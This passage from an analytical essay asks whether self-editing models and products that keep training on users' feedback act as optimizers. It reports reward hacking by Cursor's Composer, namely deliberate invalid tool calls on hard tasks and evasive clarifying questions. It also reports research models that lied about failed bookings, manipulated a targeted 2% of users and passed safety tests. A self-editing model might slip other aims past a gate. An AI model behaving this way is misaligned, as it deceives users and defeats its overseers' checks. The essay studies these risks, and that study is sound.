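The gains are small. With four answers to each of 500 problems, the gain of 0.1 points is two more correct answers out of 2,000, and the total gain on the test set is 29 more. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for that total. Picking the best of eight edits also inflates the gate scores. If eight edits had no effect and luck alone moved their scores with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would still look about 0.7 points better on average. This could explain why the total gain is larger on the gate than on the test set.

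The experiment also doesn't establish that the model's improvement helps it improve further. That would require the edited model to write better edits than the original, and the paper doesn't describe a comparison run in which the original model wrote the later edits.

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment yet. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, published by The Rio Times' automated newsroom on 26 November 2026, reported no independent replication of Fan's result. It also describes an earlier blog post by MIT researchers, in which GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model that had been repeating itself endlessly and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. Together with Fan's result, this suggests that hand-written edits are good at fixing a model that doesn't stop, but their value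 for anything else is still unclear.

### What does the searching?

The cases differ in what is searched, what does the searching and what it aims at:

| Case | What the search changes | What does the searching | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | Weights in some late layers | Programmed gradient steps | Predict the text so far |
| qTTT | Query weights | Programmed gradient steps | Predict passages of the document |
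| Ouyang's method | One matrix in each of several layers | A formula that tries no candidates | Match the layer's next internal state |
| AlphaProof, TTT-Discover | Weights, and proofs or programs | Reinforcement learning and the model's attempts | The checker's score on one problem |
| Fan's sessions | Edits to the base weights | The model, through code and test runs | Fewer unfinished answers without lower accuracy |
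| Zhang and Li's loop | Edits to the current weights | The model, then a programmed selection | Accuracy on the gate problems |

In the first three rows, engineers wrote the update, so a model that uses one is not a mesa-optimizer on that account.

The self-editing model is different because it chooses which changes to try, tests them and drops the bad ones. The model, together with its written reasoning and test runs, meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, and the options it compares are versions of its own weights. It now does the job that gradient descent did in training. Its objective came from the researchers' instructions, and in Zhang and Li's loop the gate decides which edits are kept, so a model that pursued some other aim could keep only edits that also scored well on the gate's test. This safeguard is limited because an edit can raise accuracy in mathematics and also change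 something the gate doesn't measure.

Fan and colleagues want every self-edited model tested for safety as well as task performance, then confirmed by a person before use. Their own evaluation covers accuracy and whether answers finish. Each edit is a short program, so a reviewer can read and undo it. But a reviewer who reads that an edit raised a timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers still has to test the model to learn how it now behaves.

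## Is a deployed product that keeps training on its users an optimizer?

Zhang and Li's software judged each edit to a model's weights by the edited model's answers to a fixed set of mathematics problems. Some companies instead judge new weights by how their customers react. Their products keep training after release. Each version affects what people do, and their behavior becomes training data for the next version. A version's weights usually stay frozen while it serves users, so the case for calling such a product an optimizer depends on the process around the model.

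### One turn of the loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding agent Composer this way. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to programmers.
2. The editor records how they respond to its work.
3. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
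4. The training software adjusts all the weights in the direction that the rewards suggest.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on test suites, to see whether it has become worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle begins again.

The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, 2.28% more of the improved Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

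### Other products that train on their users

Recommendation systems used such loops before chatbots did. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The model stores a list of numbers for each user and each item, and a network uses these lists to predict what a user will click or like. Training continues as the clicks come in. ByteDance copies the changed lists to the live service every few minutes, and the network's weights, which change more slowly, once a day.

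Liu and colleagues replayed seven days of advertising data to test whether frequent updates matter. They measured how often the model ranked an ad that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked. A model without updates scored about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78% and every half hour to 79.80%, so the gains shrank quickly as updates became more frequent. In a live test on one advertising model, continued training improved the same measure by 14% to 18%. Liu and colleagues don't report how out of date the comparison model was, which could account for much of that gap.

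Cursor also trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of Tab's reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. At 10% the average is −0.15, and at 25% it is zero. The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint before it can collect the data for the next step. The release and data collection take 1.5 to 2 hours.

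The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from showing fewer suggestions that they would have rejected.

Meta uses a slower loop for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. They aim to increase engagement, and describe the work as climbing a landscape whose shape they have to estimate. Most of the reward comes from a model trained on annotators' preferences. Users' behaviour, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes, only helps select training examples.

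Seven of the eight versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The best increased the share of days on which people used the characters by 8.8%, and another increased the amount of use among active users by 19.4%. Version 12, the exception, barely changed the first measure and reduced the second by 2.9%. The reward model had preferred version 12's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot toward answers on which the reward model was unreliable, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

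| Product | What the loop scores | Time per cycle | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith | Predictions of clicks and likes | Minutes for the lists, a day for the network | None described |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |
| Cursor Composer | Programmers' responses to its work | About 5 hours | Automated test suites |
| Meta's characters | Mostly annotators' preferences | About a month | Automated tests and red-team review |

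All these figures are the companies' own. The Cursor posts give neither the number of users in the tests nor margins of error.

### Two failures of Composer's reward

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

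Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it could do this deliberately, as if the network knew how its reward worked. But selection can produce the same behaviour in a network that knows nothing about rewards. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard kind of task, the model makes 90 proper calls and 10 broken ones. The proper calls lead to 18 successes, worth 1 each, and 72 failures, worth −1 each. The total is −54, so training makes proper calls less likely. Broken calls have no direct effect on training, but they become more common because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. On an easy task with 81 successes and 9 failures, the total is 72, so proper calls become more likely.

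After many rounds, the broken calls are concentrated on hard tasks, as Cursor observed. This only requires the network to tell hard tasks from easy ones. A network that sought reward would also make broken calls on hard tasks, since a reward of 0 is better than an average of −0.6, so the pattern alone can't show whether the network seeks reward.

The other failure involved clarifying questions, which users want when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking a question, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward stops favoring holding back once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, but a quirk that the post doesn't specify meant that Composer's reward never stopped favoring it. Cursor noticed the falling share of edits through monitoring and changed the reward before the drop became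 steep.

This behaviour requires some internal estimate of which edits are risky. Jain presumes that Tab has learned a similar estimate of whether a user will accept a suggestion. A network with such an estimate could still follow a stored rule, "if unsure, ask", without comparing the rewards for asking and editing. Turner's argument about reward implies that training would strengthen that rule too.

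Other evidence about whether such networks seek reward is mixed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks there to get a better reward. But a network could also have learned these tricks as habits, triggered by features of the simulation, because they were rewarded in training.

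In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave models trained on simulated users a hidden place to write their reasoning. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More noticeably, the reasoning had become distorted towards justifying whatever training had rewarded, which fits a trained habit at least as well as a plan to earn reward.

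Researchers could test a frozen checkpoint by telling it in its prompt that broken calls are now penalized more heavily than failures. A network that sought reward and believed the prompt would stop making broken calls at once, while a network with a trained habit would probably continue until someone retrained it. Cursor reports no such test. Selection by the loop is enough to explain both failures, and it is the simpler explanation.

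The difference matters for repairs. If the loop selected the behaviour, correcting the reward should remove it after some more training, but a network that sought reward might look for another gap. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, since a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. In both cases, it did not. Users' complaints could not discourage broken calls while Cursor was discarding the examples.

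### Where the search happens

Each checkpoint is like the frozen Go network in the third section. If programmers began to prefer shorter suggestions, a frozen Tab would continue as before, but the loop would respond within a few cycles because shorter suggestions would earn more reward. The loop searches through versions of the weights, scores their behaviour with a written reward rule and moves towards versions that score better. It therefore meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, even if no checkpoint does.

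Ordinary training, which Demski classed as selection, can try millions of settings of the weights without affecting anyone. A deployed product that keeps training on its users is closer to control, because people use each checkpoint and their reactions change the conditions for the next one.

The company can also be correctly described as the optimizer if the system's boundary includes its staff, who write the reward, read the charts and can stop the process. But Composer's share of edits fell although nobody at Cursor wanted it to, so the automated part was optimizing something different from the company's aim.

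A feedback loop can also form without anyone designing it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes how people generate text with a language model and share the results they like online, where developers collect them to train the next model. People are more likely to share a correct trip plan than a wrong one, so their choices act as a reward. The paper's experiments imitated this process. A model attempted planning tasks, and the next generation trained on the valid solutions. Later generations solved more of the tasks.

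### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Ordinary training assumes that the choice of model doesn't affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when it does. In the paper's example, a bank charges more interest when it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher interest makes default more likely.

Suppose a video site predicts the chance that a viewer will finish a film, and promotes the film more when the prediction is higher. The true chance is 70%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. This is Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example with numbers filled in. If the site predicts 50%, 70% of viewers finish. After retraining on that data, the model predicts 70%, and 75% finish. With further retraining, the model predicts 75%, then 76.25%, and its predictions settle at about 76.7%, where the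 prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

The stable model doesn't have the lowest error. If the site predicts that 90% of viewers will finish, only 80% do. The average squared error is still lower, at 0.170 compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because viewers who finish 80% of the time are more predictable. Retraining doesn't lead to this lower error because each round takes the latest data as given, but a search that compared deployments by their results would find it.

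Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. They also show that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is violated. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, and treatment cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. If the model predicts 60%, doctors treat the patients and the new data show a risk of 20%. The retrained model then predicts 20%, nobody gets treatment and the risk returns to 60%, so repeated retraining alternates between the two predictions forever.

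Their remedy is to pick at random among several models. In this example, the hospital could predict just above 50% for a random quarter of patients and just below 50% for the rest. The average risk is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%, so no single model would fit the combined data better. Farina and Perdomo prove that such a mixture exists no matter how predictions affect the data, and that their method finds one with far fewer model releases than earlier methods. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that many ordinary online learning methods also reach this kind of stability.

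A stable result can still be bad. The hospital's mixture gives everyone nearly the same prediction and decides treatment by chance. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable model has the highest possible error once its effect on the data is included.

### Incentives that an outer loop can uncover

A system that predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and ask when a change in the training method would reveal it.

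In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its own next move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers trained the agent on its immediate reward only, so it should defect, and with ordinary policy gradient training it almost always did.

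They then added population-based training, which trains several agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many agents now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations, even though the reward was the same. Agents that had been cooperating ranked higher because they were benefiting from their own past choices. Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop such as population-based training. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, because its current action usually matched its previous one and the software credited the current action with the previous one's benefits.

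Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which reading about a topic increases a user's interest in it, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy improved faster, and the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Moving the learners between copies of the environment removed the incentive in the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender. Because the researchers built these shifts into the simulation, the experiment shows that a training method can increase them but doesn't measure how large they are on real platforms.

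Tab's published training formula doesn't credit a suggestion with its effect on the situations users bring later. But the release process can add an outer loop. When a company runs versions side by side for a week and keeps the one with the most engagement, the winner gets credit for any change it caused in its users. This resembles the ranking step in population-based training, even if each version trains only on immediate rewards. None of the companies reports looking for this effect.

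### Recommenders that change preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested recommenders on simulated users whose tastes shift with what they see. In the simulation, users with some tastes choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. They compared a myopic recommender, which maximizes engagement at each step, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. They scored the chosen items by the users' current tastes, by their original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

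| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes to ones that were easy to satisfy, but it served users badly by their original standards. The myopic one also shifted their tastes, though less. Adding the other two scores to the objective reduced engagement somewhat and kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been. The approach still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of the users learned from past clicks. However, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where manipulation would increase engagement, and real preferences are more complicated than those in the experiment.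 A random recommender is also only a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

Williams and colleagues found more alarming behaviour in language models, again with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Within a few rounds, the model told users that a failed booking had succeeded and encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted approval. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The training data covered very few of the ways real users respond, and the researchers acknowledge that one setting was unrealistic. The 2% result still matters because a company that looks only at average satisfaction would miss the harm.

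### What changes with review and with speed

A check before release removes some candidates from the search, including ones that the reward favours, but it only catches faults that it measures. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the manipulation. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

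Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but only if they read the conversations where those problems appear. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about a one in three chance of seeing any. Meta describes a red-team review before each release, and about a month between versions leaves time for one. Cursor describes only automated tests for Composer. At five hours per cycle, a review that takes a day would cover at most about one checkpoint in five.

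Short cycles have safety advantages, since each update can be small and a company can replace a bad checkpoint the same day. But small losses can accumulate. If the tests allow any drop of up to 0.2 points because that is within the noise, a hundred releases could lose 20 points in total without any of them failing. At Composer's pace, that would take about three weeks. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with its predecessor would catch this.

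Updating a product more often doesn't make its users change faster. Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough to learn whether the programmer kept it but not whether the code caused trouble months later. Performative prediction also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, while a person's habits depend on every version they have used. A company could measure slow effects by keeping a random group of users on an old version for several months and comparing them with everyone else.
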